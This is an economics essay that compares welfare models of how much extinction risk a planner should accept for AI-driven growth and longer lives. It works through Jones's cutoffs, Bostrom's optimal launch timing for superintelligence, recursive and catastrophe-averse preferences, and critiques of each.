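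Errors in measuring income could make the elasticities estimated by comparing people too low. But to turn a true elasticity of 2.17 into a measured 0.52, errors would have to account for about three-quarters of the differences in recorded income, which is hard to believe for averages across groups of workers. The formula gives a higher elasticity when v is low, so Americans' lower incomes in the past help explain the gap between the estimates, but not by much. For log utility to produce an elasticity of 1.6, v would have to be about 1.7, which would require Americans to have been some 76 times poorer than today. New goods would have the opposite of the needed effect, because they slow the rise in the value of life.

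A more likely explanation is that other things changed along with income. Medicine improved, people could expect a longer and healthier old age, and attitudes to danger at work may have shifted. Any of these could raise what people pay for safety even if their incomes stayed the same, but a comparison over time attributes the whole increase to income. Comparisons between workers in the same year mostly avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about γ. However, if AI transformed medicine as well as incomes, its effects might resemble the historical changes more closely.

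On balance, the evidence favours a γ of about 1 to 1.5 over the 2 or 3 that produces Jones's most cautious results. It doesn't rule out 2, which is Chetty's upper limit and close to what the health data imply. Even within the favoured range, the cutoff for 10 percent growth falls from 36 percent to 10 percent as γ rises.

### How far the models go beyond the data

All these estimates come from incomes that people have already had. The richest country in Viscusi and Masterman's data had an income per person of $84,630, only about one and a half times the American figure. Hall and Jones's data cover a threefold rise in income. In Jones's second model, by contrast, 10 percent annual growth raises consumption twofold in seven years, tenfold in 23 years and about 22,000-fold in a century.

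The next table shows how much depends on those later gains. It gives the cutoffs in Jones's second model for 10 percent growth if consumption above some level adds nothing to utility, with or without the technology.

| Highest consumption that still adds utility | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 times today's | 12% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 55 times today's | 20% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
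| No limit | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |

When only the first doubling counts, all three planners accept a risk between 1 and 2.2 percent. Their large disagreement comes almost entirely from how they value consumption above twice today's American average. Many individuals already consume that much, but no large country does on average. The top row gives a lower limit on the acceptable risk for each γ, since any benefit from consumption above that level would raise it.

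At γ = 2 or 3, nearly all of the cutoff comes from raising consumption to ten times today's level. Under log utility, two-thirds of it comes from gains beyond that level. At every γ, the results for infinite consumption depend on extrapolation. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes utility without a ceiling as a "counterfactual case", but estimates of γ near or below 1 are common. Those estimates can't rule out a ceiling at much higher incomes.

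In Jones's first model, the choice of whether to start doesn't depend on curvature when γ is 1 or more, so it requires no extrapolation of utility to higher incomes. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, a planner with γ = 2 stops when average consumption reaches about $63,000, a level many Americans have already reached. Utility at higher incomes could reverse the decision to stop only if the value of life started falling again relative to consumption, which would require a γ below 0.9 over a wide range of incomes.

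The cautious answer therefore depends fairly little on extrapolation. But it requires a γ of about 2 between $40,000 and $63,000 a year, where comparisons between American workers suggest a value below 1. A log-utility planner's γ is closer to those estimates, but she keeps running the technology until the average person consumes $2.2 million a year, far beyond the incomes that any of these studies cover.

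## Longer lives as a benefit of the technology

Planners with γ of 2 or more are cautious because extra consumption does little for people who are already well off. Longer lives would not be subject to this limit. Jones expects that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent a year would also lower death rates, for instance by curing cancer and heart disease. When he adds this benefit to his second model, even the planner with γ = 3 accepts a one-in-four chance of extinction.

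### Why extra years keep their value

Each extra year of life adds a full year's utility, u(c), so apart from discounting, the tenth extra year is worth as much as the first. By contrast, when γ = 2, the tenth doubling of consumption adds only 1/512 as much utility as the first. Extinction also takes away years of life, so Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk.

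His first model shows this most simply. If the yearly risk of extinction is δ and the yearly risk of dying from anything else is m, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters to her. Suppose a technology brings a yearly extinction risk of 0.4 percent, which means humanity would last 250 years on average, but cuts the ordinary death rate by 0.5 percentage points. Everyone becomes slightly less likely to die in any given year, so the planner adopts the technology even if it produces no growth.

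In the second model, the death rate, m, is part of the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m. Jones starts with a death rate of 1 percent a year, or a life expectancy of 100 years, and supposes that the technology halves the death rate. Life expectancy doubles to 200 years and the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. An endless stream of constant utility is then worth 66.7 years of that utility instead of 50. If consumption never changed, the risk cutoff would be 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent, whatever the utility function.

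The table separates the two benefits. The "longer lives only" column applies Jones's formula with growth kept at 2 percent, and the other columns come from Jones.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth only | Longer lives only | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

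At γ = 2, longer lives alone account for almost nine-tenths of the combined cutoff for growth and longer lives. They also make the cutoff much less sensitive to curvature. Raising γ from 1.01 to 3 divides the cutoff for growth alone by 18 but only halves the combined cutoff. The value of a year of life, v0, matters less too, because a higher v0 raises both what people would gain from extra years and what they would lose in an extinction.

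Jones's model gives people the same chance of dying at every age, so halving the death rate doubles the average lifespan. Real adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years. To double lifespans as in the model, medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing.

### Patience and the number of people

Jones then has the planner give more weight to the future by lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which reduces the effective discount rate without the technology to 0.55 percent. These are his cutoffs for infinite consumption.

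| Curvature γ | Usual discounting, same lifespans | Usual discounting, longer lives | Less discounting, same lifespans | Less discounting, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

If the technology leaves lifespans unchanged, patience lowers the cutoff. If it halves mortality, the same patience raises the cutoff above 90 percent, even at γ = 3, because the effective discount rate with the technology is then only 0.05 percent. At that rate, a constant stream of utility is worth 2,000 years of utility, compared with 182 years at 0.55 percent.

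Jones chose −0.45 percent to keep these sums finite. If the technology cut the death rate to 0.45 percent instead of 0.5, the effective rate would be zero, welfare would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. This would happen at every value of γ, even those that put a ceiling on the utility of a single year, because the number of years that count would have no limit.

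Most of this welfare goes to people not yet born. At an effective rate of 0.05 percent, about 61 percent of it arrives after the first thousand years. Jones keeps the birth rate per person constant while the death rate falls, so the annual population growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After a thousand years, the population is 148 times what it would otherwise have been.

He acknowledges this concern and offers a second example to show that it isn't important. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for LE years, and every year of life brings utility u(c). Without discounting, steady-state welfare is

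W = (1 − P) × N × LE × u(c)

where P is the risk of extinction. Doubling LE doubles W, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. The population no longer grows for ever, but it still doubles, because as many babies are born each year as before and they live twice as long. If the number of births fell by half when lifespans doubled, perhaps because land or resources limited the population, the same number of people would be alive at any time. Total welfare would not change, and the planner would accept no risk at all for longer lives.

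The assumption about births also matters in the main model. The next table varies only who counts and how births respond, keeping infinite consumption, halved mortality and γ = 2 fixed. It assumes births and deaths are both 1 percent a year today, so the population is steady and the effective discount rate is ρ.

| Whose welfare counts | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with births per person constant (Jones) | 30% | 91% |
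| Everyone, with births per year constant | 23% | 34% |
| Everyone, with population size constant | 7% | 3% |
| Only people now alive | 24% | 36% |

Jones's 91 percent cutoff therefore depends on a population that keeps growing. With a constant number of births, patience still raises the cutoff, but only to about a third. With a constant population, patience lowers it, as it does when lifespans stay the same. For people now alive, the cutoff is highest, at 52 percent, if they don't discount the future at all.

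Some planners give less weight to population size. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* allows for this by raising population to a power ν between 0 and 1 in the welfare function, so that welfare is total utility at ν = 1 and average utility at ν = 0. With this weighting, the cutoff in Jones's steady-state example is 1 − 2^(−ν), which is 50 percent at ν = 1, 29 percent at ν = 0.5 and zero at ν = 0. Setting ν = 0 is hard to accept because it implies that a death is no loss if somebody equally well off replaces the person who dies. But ν = 1 implies that creating an extra person is as good as extending a life, which many people also reject.

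### Extinction now and extinction later

Growiec and Prettner leave lifespans out of their calculations, but they also find that greater patience can either raise or lower the limit on extinction risk. The table shows how their limits for immediate and delayed extinction change with the discount rate when growth is 30 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable extinction date, γ = 1 | Same, γ = 2 | Largest acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1 | Same, γ = 2 |
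|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 years | 225 years | 34% | 0.0013% |
| 3% | 42 years | 379 years | 45% | 0.0012% |
| 1% | 85 years | 1,186 years | 69% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2% | 267 years | 6,551 years | 88% | 0.0002% |

A more patient planner is always less willing to accept extinction that is certain, because the planner gives more weight to the years that people would lose. Patience can have the opposite effect on an immediate risk, because survivors get an endless future of fast growth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a more patient population would accept more of this risk. Their results show this under log utility, but at γ = 2 greater patience reduces the acceptable risk by a factor of about six.

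The difference comes from A(g), the average yearly benefit of growth in the cutoff formula, which equals g/(r + (γ−1)g). At γ = 2, A(g) approaches 1 for every growth rate as the discount rate r approaches zero, so the technology adds nothing in the limit. Under log utility, A(g) is g/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero, and the cutoff approaches 1 − 1.75/30, or 94 percent. The numbers at γ = 2 are very small because the model's subsistence level is low, but the acceptable risk falls with the discount rate even if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. In that case, it falls from 8.7 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 1.4 percent at 0.2 percent.

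At γ = 0.7, some of the paper's comparisons have no answer, because welfare is infinite whenever (1−γ)g is at least as large as the discount rate. Without AI, growth is 1.75 percent, so (1−γ)g is 0.525 percent. If the discount rate is 1 percent, welfare is finite without AI and infinite with it, and the planner accepts any immediate risk short of certainty. If the discount rate is 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite with or without AI, and the paper marks these cases "not defined". Expected welfare then gives the planner no reason to prefer a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction to a 99 percent chance. Yet she still rejects certain extinction, even a billion years from now, because total welfare before then would be finite.

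### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) avoids sums over endless generations by counting only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be able to cure disease and reverse ageing if it goes well. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

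His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Somebody who faced that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

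(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom also allows life after the launch to be better than life now. If its quality is q1, compared with q0 today, and the death rate falls from m0 to m1, the limit is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. It is 33 percent if people gain only 20 years, or 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

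This is Jones's model of longer lives without births, discounting or consumption growth. Discounting explains most of the difference between his cutoffs and Bostrom's. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40 years, and the limit drops from 97 to 44 percent. If Jones's planner also expected mortality to fall to 0.07 percent a year, her cutoff at the usual effective rate would be 46 percent before counting any growth.

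### How long to wait

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. His later models let the planner wait while researchers make the technology safer. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk every year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. With an initial risk p0, a continuous rate of safety progress s and a discount rate ρ, the best time to launch is

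t* = (1/s) × log[p0 × (m0 + ρ + s)/(m0 − m1)]

or immediately if this is negative.

Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the planner waits 9.4 years and launches when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. One more year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so further waiting would do as much harm as good.

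Very slow and very fast progress in safety work both favour an early launch. With the same initial risk, the planner launches immediately if safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. She waits 8.8 years if it removes 5 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent.

Bostrom then discounts future years at 3 percent, makes life after the launch twice as good as life today, and assumes diminishing returns to additional years of life. The table applies his formulas to safety progress of 10 percent a year. Each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

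| Initial risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Diminishing returns to years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the extra years of life lie far in the future, while people who die at launch lose years that are close. A better life after launch shortens the delay, since each year of waiting is a year without the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the delay instead of lengthening it.

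These delays look short partly because the planner launches while the risk is still high. In the last column, when the initial risk is 50 or 80 percent, she launches with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

The option to wait removes one troubling feature of Jones's singularity results. In Jones's model with γ of 1 or below, an infinite benefit justifies any risk short of certainty. With the option to wait, a planner facing an initial risk of 50 percent and discounting at 3 percent would wait 3.6 years even if life after the launch were infinitely good, because an enormous benefit makes a successful launch more important and waiting makes success more likely. For the same reason, the delay hardly depends on whether a successful launch gives people 1,400 years or a million. Without discounting, it changes only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

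Bostrom also considers the case where safety progress speeds up once researchers have a complete system to study. For many settings, the best plan is then to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the planner launches earlier after good results than after bad ones.

The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. With an initial risk of 50 percent, progress of 10 percent a year and no discounting, someone with ten years left would wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch.

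### Diminishing returns to years of life

Unlike consumption, extra years of life have no diminishing returns in these models, but only because the models add years up one for one. A person needn't value them that way. Bostrom suggests that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although someone who simply counted years would be indifferent.

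To model this, he gives a life of x years a utility proportional to

x^(1−λ)

where λ is curvature over years of life. (He writes γ for it.) At λ = 0, every year counts equally. As λ rises, a long life is worth less than the same number of years divided among several people. Estimates from health economics put the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses values of λ of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35. The table in the previous part uses 0.26. At 0.35, the delay for an initial risk of 50 percent rises from 8.4 to 9 years.

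λ plays the same role for length of life that γ plays for consumption. In a simple example, a person has 40 years left, doesn't discount future years, and can take one gamble that either kills her now or gives her a longer life of the same quality.

| Curvature over years, λ | Largest risk for 80 years | Largest risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83% |
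| 0.85 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 3.4% | 16% |

Readers can use the middle column to estimate their own λ. Anyone who would refuse a 40 percent chance of immediate death in return for 40 extra years has a λ above 0.26. Someone who would risk no more than 10 percent for those years has a λ of about 0.85 and should refuse 1,400 years if the risk is above 41 percent. Bostrom's range of 0.15 to 0.35 therefore seems low for people who dislike gambling with their lives, although it comes from studies of how people value different lifespans.

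The best delay changes less than these cutoffs do. In one example, the discount rate is 3 percent, life is twice as good after the launch, and safety progress cuts an initial risk of 50 percent by 10 percent a year. Raising λ from 0 to 0.85 then lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to about 12 years, so the planner launches at a risk of 14 percent instead of 25 percent.

At λ = 1 or more, this function makes immediate death infinitely bad, so the person refuses every gamble, however small the risk. CRRA utility has the same defect at very low consumption. A function with a ceiling avoids it. For example, if the utility of x more years is x/(x + 6.67), 40 years provide six-sevenths of the maximum possible utility. Someone with 40 years left then accepts a risk of at most 14 percent, even for an endless life. A planner with γ = 2 accepts the same maximum risk for infinite consumption when the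 alternative is today's level forever.

Bostrom discusses a stricter version of this idea, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. The benefits of superintelligence would then be smaller, the young would have more to lose from an early launch, and the best delay would be much longer. He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

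That study is good evidence that very old people still value being alive. But it provides little evidence about the value of a ninth century of life, which the calculation for 1,400 years depends on. Nobody has lived long enough to report whether healthy years eventually become less valuable, just as nobody has consumed a thousand times the American average.

### Objections to leaving out the future

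Critics have objected most strongly to Bostrom's exclusion of future people. If only people now alive count, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each of them, and the loss of all later generations doesn't matter. This exclusion accounts for much of the high tolerance for risk in his results. Bostrom says in the paper that he is examining one perspective, that existential risk becomes a central concern if future people count, and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. He has since added that this perspective isn't his complete moral position, but that he thinks it deserves a place in one. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

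This is a fair defence of studying the view, but people can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether any exist. Many people now alive want humanity to continue, and a model of their interests could include that wish. The paper does allow for concern about relatives, and suggests that love for children, who would benefit from waiting, and love for parents, who would benefit from haste, may roughly cancel out. But this covers only relatives who are already alive.

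Even a modest concern for the future changes the recommended launch date a great deal. With an initial risk of 50 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year and no discounting, people could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4 if they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to 6.3 percent. Expected lifespan changes slowly near the best date for present people, so they can make future generations much safer while giving up fairly little themselves.

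Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the expected share of the population killed at launch. His simplest calculation therefore gives the same score to a 97 percent chance of extinction and to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the gamble on extinction is worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

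Bostrom has replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also sees a possible moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance, and notes that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The first reply is correct, and his later models favor waiting in many cases where the simplest one favors launching. But those models still assign the lottery and the launch the same value whenever the share of people killed by the lottery equals the probability that the launch kills everyone. The difference between killing and allowing progress is also less clear if the people launching the system expect that it may well kill everyone.

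The models also assume that everyone who survives gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people did and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit in the simplest calculation would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If only one person in a hundred did, the limit would be 25 percent. The other 99 percent would then be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit, which the average doesn't show.

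Critics have also asked why medicine couldn't lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, and he works out cases in which the ordinary death rate falls before launch. If it fell to the level he assumes after launch, the best delay would rise from 6.7 to 14.1 years, given an initial risk of 50 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year, 3 percent discounting and life twice as good after launch. With no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, there would be no reason to launch while any risk remained, because people would already have the longer lives.

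## Attitudes to extinction that a single curvature number cannot express

In CRRA models, γ determines four things. The first two are how much people dislike risky consumption and how much they dislike consumption that is uneven over time. The third is how much a planner who adds up everyone's utility dislikes inequality. At γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone on $10,000 a year as to someone on $40,000, and at γ = 2 it is worth 16 times as much. The fourth is how quickly the value of life rises with income.

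The four need not go together. Someone can be very averse to risk and still not mind a few lean years before some good ones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner warn that their utility function ties humanity's willingness to accept existential risk to people's preference for smooth consumption, and that the relationship between the two isn't obvious.

None of γ's four roles is to measure aversion to extinction itself. At every γ, if consumption is constant and she doesn't discount, the planner in these models is indifferent between 100 more years of humanity for certain and an even chance of 200 years or none. A high γ makes her cautious only because it makes the gains from growth small. Economists have several ways to let these roles vary more independently, and some make the planner less cautious.

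### Separating risk from time

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed the best-known way of separating the first two jobs in 1989. Economists call their preferences recursive, because the value of a path today depends on its value from next year on. The planner first replaces the uncertain future with M, the certain future that she would find equally good. She then combines M with this year's consumption, c, to get V, the value of the whole path:

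M = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

V = [(1−β)·c^(1−η) + β·M^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η))

Here E is the expected value, V′ is next year's value of V, and β is the weight on the future. The parameter α measures aversion to risk, and η measures dislike of uneven consumption over time. If α and η are equal, the preferences are the same as CRRA utility without the constant ū.

V is zero after death, so if α is 1 or more, any chance of death makes M zero. Some models of saving avoid this by leaving the death term out of the average, but this is worse because a risk of death then raises M when α is above 1. At α = 2, for example, a 10 percent chance of death raises M by 11 percent. If α is below 1, a probability P of death multiplies M by (1−P)^(1/(1−α)), so the risk lowers M, as it should.

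Cordoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity*, used these preferences to avoid the implausibly low or negative values that the standard model can give for poor people's lives. Their solution needs an α below 1, which they combined with an η above 1. The published version, *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017), notes that such preferences can be homothetic, meaning that choices depend on proportions and not on how rich someone is. A year of life is then worth the same number of years of consumption to everybody, however much people dislike uneven consumption. That fits the comparisons between workers better than γ = 2 does.

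Cordoba and Ripoll study health and longevity, but their recursive formula can also be applied to extinction risk. Suppose a technology either kills everyone at once or permanently multiplies consumption by K. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is then 1 − K^(−(1−α)), and η drops out because consumption is constant on both paths. For a year of life to be worth six years of consumption, α must be 5/6.

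| Consumption multiplied by | CRRA, γ = 2 | CRRA, γ = 1 | Recursive, any η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| 55 | 14% | 40% | 49% |
| Infinity | 14% | 100% | 100% |

A planner with homothetic preferences and η = 2 dislikes uneven consumption as much as a CRRA planner with γ = 2, but she accepts more existential risk than a planner with log utility. The CRRA planner is cautious because the value of life rises quickly with income, and homothetic preferences remove that rise.

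The formula has a further problem when η is above 1. *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016) shows that at realistic death rates its only solution is a utility of zero everywhere. For example, with α = 5/6, η = 2 and β = 0.98, a nonzero solution requires the yearly risk of death to stay below 0.34 percent forever, and old people's death rates are many times higher. A planner who applies the formula to humanity as a whole needs only the yearly extinction risk to stay that low, so this objection need not apply to the last column of the table.

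### Two planners who agree about consumption

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, avoid Epstein and Zin's preferences for a different reason. Those preferences can violate monotonicity, so a planner may choose a plan that turns out worse than another available plan however the uncertainty resolves. The paper leaves yearly utility alone and changes how the planner treats risk to total utility over time.

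In a two-period example, yearly utility is 6 + log c and consumption today is 1. Two planners both rank risk-free consumption paths by S, the sum of utility over the two periods. They therefore dislike uneven consumption equally. For example, both are indifferent between consuming 1 in each period and consuming 0.5 and then 2. The first planner maximises the expected value of S, while the second maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−0.2S), which rises more slowly as S grows.

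A technology would double consumption in the second period, with some chance of killing everyone before that period starts. S is 12 without the technology. With it, S is 12.69 if people survive and 6 if they don't. The first planner accepts a risk P if

(1−P) × 12.69 + P × 6 > 12

so her cutoff is 10.4 percent. The same comparison with 1 − e^(−0.2S) in place of S gives the second planner a cutoff of 5.3 percent. If the 0.2 were 0.5, it would be 1.5 percent. No observation of how these planners spread consumption over time could reveal the difference.

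### An experiment with climate collapse

Bommier and colleagues tested the idea on climate change. They built a simple model that approximates one of Nordhaus's and added a yearly risk that the economy collapses, permanently cutting consumption by 85 percent. The background risk of collapse is 0.001 percent a year. Tripling the carbon in the atmosphere raises that risk by 0.01 percentage points in their low-risk version and by 1 percentage point in their high-risk version.

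One planner adds up utility and discounts it at 1.5 percent a year, in addition to discounting for the risk of collapse. The other doesn't discount for time alone but maximises the expected value of (1 − e^(−εS))/ε, where S is total utility before the collapse. The value of ε is set so that both planners would save and invest almost identically if pollution had no effect on the risk.

When pollution does affect the risk, the two planners choose different policies. In the low-risk version, the discounting planner never switches to cleaner technology and lets carbon rise almost as if there were no danger. The other planner starts to switch after 15 periods and never lets carbon reach twice its pre-industrial level. In the high-risk version, the other planner immediately diverts about 40 percent of output to cutting emissions. The discounting planner facing the high risk behaves much like the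 other planner facing the low one, so changing the preferences has about the same effect as making the danger 100 times greater. The abstract of the journal version, *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (2015), omits the 100-fold figure but still concludes that a fairly high discount rate is compatible with strong action against an unlikely catastrophe.

The model's value of life is reasonable in the main runs. With the assumed collapse and a γ of 2.1, a year of ordinary life is worth about 6.2 years of consumption, close to Jones's figure. Bommier and colleagues also tried a collapse to $10 a year, which they say could stand for extinction. In those runs, a year of life is worth about 1,100 years of consumption. The value is so high for the same reason as it is with Growiec and Prettner's very low subsistence level, so those runs deserve less weight.

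### Why the difference is so large

If consumption and the yearly risk δ are constant, the paper's formulas imply that the second planner will give up 1 + ρ/δ times as much consumption to reduce the risk as the discounting planner, whose rate of impatience is ρ. At ρ = 1.5 percent, that is 2.5 times as much when δ is 1 percent and 16 times when δ is 0.1 percent.

The second planner is more cautious because she values consumption differently, not because she fears extinction more. At today's consumption, both planners attach the same value to every possible extinction date. But her total can never exceed 1/ε, and if humanity is likely to last a long time, the total will get close to 1/ε whether people are rich or not. So she is willing to give up a lot of consumption for safety.

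The same reasoning applies to Jones's one-off gamble. If consumption jumps to a new level and stays there, the second planner's cutoff is the ordinary cutoff multiplied by δ/(δ + ρ), where δ is now the yearly extinction risk that remains whether or not the planner takes the gamble. The table uses log utility, v = 6 and ρ = 1.5 percent.

| Remaining yearly risk | Cutoff for doubling consumption | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
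|---|---|---|
| Discounting planner, any risk | 10.4% | 100% |
| Second planner, 1% | 4.1% | 40% |
| Second planner, 0.1% | 0.65% | 6.3% |
| Second planner, 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.07% |

Under log utility, even infinite consumption therefore no longer justifies near-certain extinction, because humanity's total welfare has a ceiling. Yearly utility can still rise without limit.

These results depend on attributing the whole 1.5 percent to risk aversion. If people are simply impatient, ε should be smaller and the cutoffs higher. When Bommier and colleagues lowered ρ to 0.1 percent and adjusted ε to match, the two planners' climate policies became very similar, mostly because the discounting planner became stricter. Even then, by the formula, the second planner would pay 11 times as much for safety as the first at a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, so planners with similar policies can still value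 safety very differently.

More aversion to risk doesn't always increase spending on safety either. Suppose the planners in the two-period example can pay for protection out of first-period consumption. To remove one percentage point of risk, the first planner gives up about 6 percent of that consumption, however high the risk. The second, who is more risk-averse, gives up about 10 percent when the risk is 5 percent, but only 5.4 percent when it is 50 percent and 4.1 percent when it is 80 percent. She gives up less at high risks because she is likely to pay and die anyway, the outcome she most wants to avoid.

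*Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* also favours this broader kind of preferences, known as risk-sensitive, and uses them to model a planner who weighs consumption against deaths in a pandemic.

### One shared risk or many separate ones

People who think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10 percent of the population may want more conservative cutoffs, as Jones notes. If extinction counts as twice as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, the cutoff for 10 percent growth in his second model falls from 36 to 22 percent under log utility, and from 4.9 to 2.5 percent at γ = 2. If it counts as ten times as bad, the cutoffs fall to 5.4 and 0.5 percent.

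One argument for treating shared risk as worse than independent risk comes from evolution. Suppose each member of a species has an even chance of leaving one or three surviving offspring. If the chances are independent, the population doubles every generation and grows 1,024-fold in ten. If everyone has a good or bad generation together, it typically grows only 243-fold, because it triples in each of five generations and stays the same size in the other five. Natural selection should therefore favour individuals who avoid shared risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes Robson and Samuelson (2010) for this conclusion. Extinction is the extreme case, since no later generation can make up for it.

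Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, apply the argument to discounting. A selfish person adds her own yearly risk of death to the extinction risk and discounts by the sum, since she dies either way. Someone who cares about her descendants subtracts the birth rate from that sum. If births equal deaths, only the extinction risk remains, so reproduction insures a family against its members' deaths but not against human extinction. The insurance is incomplete for genes, because a child carries only half of each parent's genome.

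This argument is weaker than it appears. If the birth rate stays the same, one more percentage point of individual mortality raises a family's discount rate as much as one more point of extinction risk. The effects differ if births rise to replace the dead, or if the planner gives less weight to population size. With the population weight ν from the previous section, a point of extinction risk adds one point to the discount rate, while a point of individual mortality adds only ν points.

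Recovery can make a large difference even to Jones's planner. If 10 percent of people died and births then closed 2 percent of the population gap each year, she would lose 5 percent of future welfare at an effective discount rate of 2 percent, and about 2 percent at a rate of 0.55 percent. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, she would lose 10 percent at either rate. Jones's equivalence therefore holds only if a population never recovers from a disaster.

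Growiec and Prettner also find an opposing effect, in which extinction risk makes people discount the future more and so reduces their incentive to prevent extinction. Suppose the discount rate without extinction risk is 2 percent. If the only danger is a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, removing it is worth 2.4 years of present utility, but cutting a yearly risk of 2 percent to 1.9 percent is worth just 0.64 years. This paradox applies only to reductions of a fixed size. Removing the whole 2 percent would be worth 25 years.

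In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight people put on extinction would add to the discount rate. But at γ = 2, as the previous section showed, a higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, so under their adjustment a planner who puts extra weight on extinction would accept a higher risk of it.

Economists who study public risks disagree about whether a planner should be averse to catastrophes. According to Bommier and colleagues, Keeney (1980) and Fishburn (1984) hold that society should prefer a certain number of deaths to a gamble with the same average. Fleurbaey (2010) argues for the opposite preference, because a planner may dislike the inequality between those who die and those who live, which is absent when everyone shares the same fate.

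Catastrophe aversion can also override what everyone wants. Suppose a planner must choose between a 9 percent chance that everybody dies and a lottery that kills exactly 10 percent of people. People who care only about their own survival all prefer the 9 percent risk, but a sufficiently catastrophe-averse planner chooses the lottery and accepts more expected deaths. The evolutionary argument can't justify her choice, because it explains why people might fear shared risks without showing that they should. She can better defend it by arguing that people who want humanity to continue have their own reason to choose the lottery, and that she can count that wish without overruling anybody.

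### When nobody knows the probability

All these planners know the probability of extinction. A planner who is averse to ambiguity dislikes not knowing it, in addition to disliking the risk itself. Under the simplest rule, maxmin, she judges each option by the worst probability she considers plausible.

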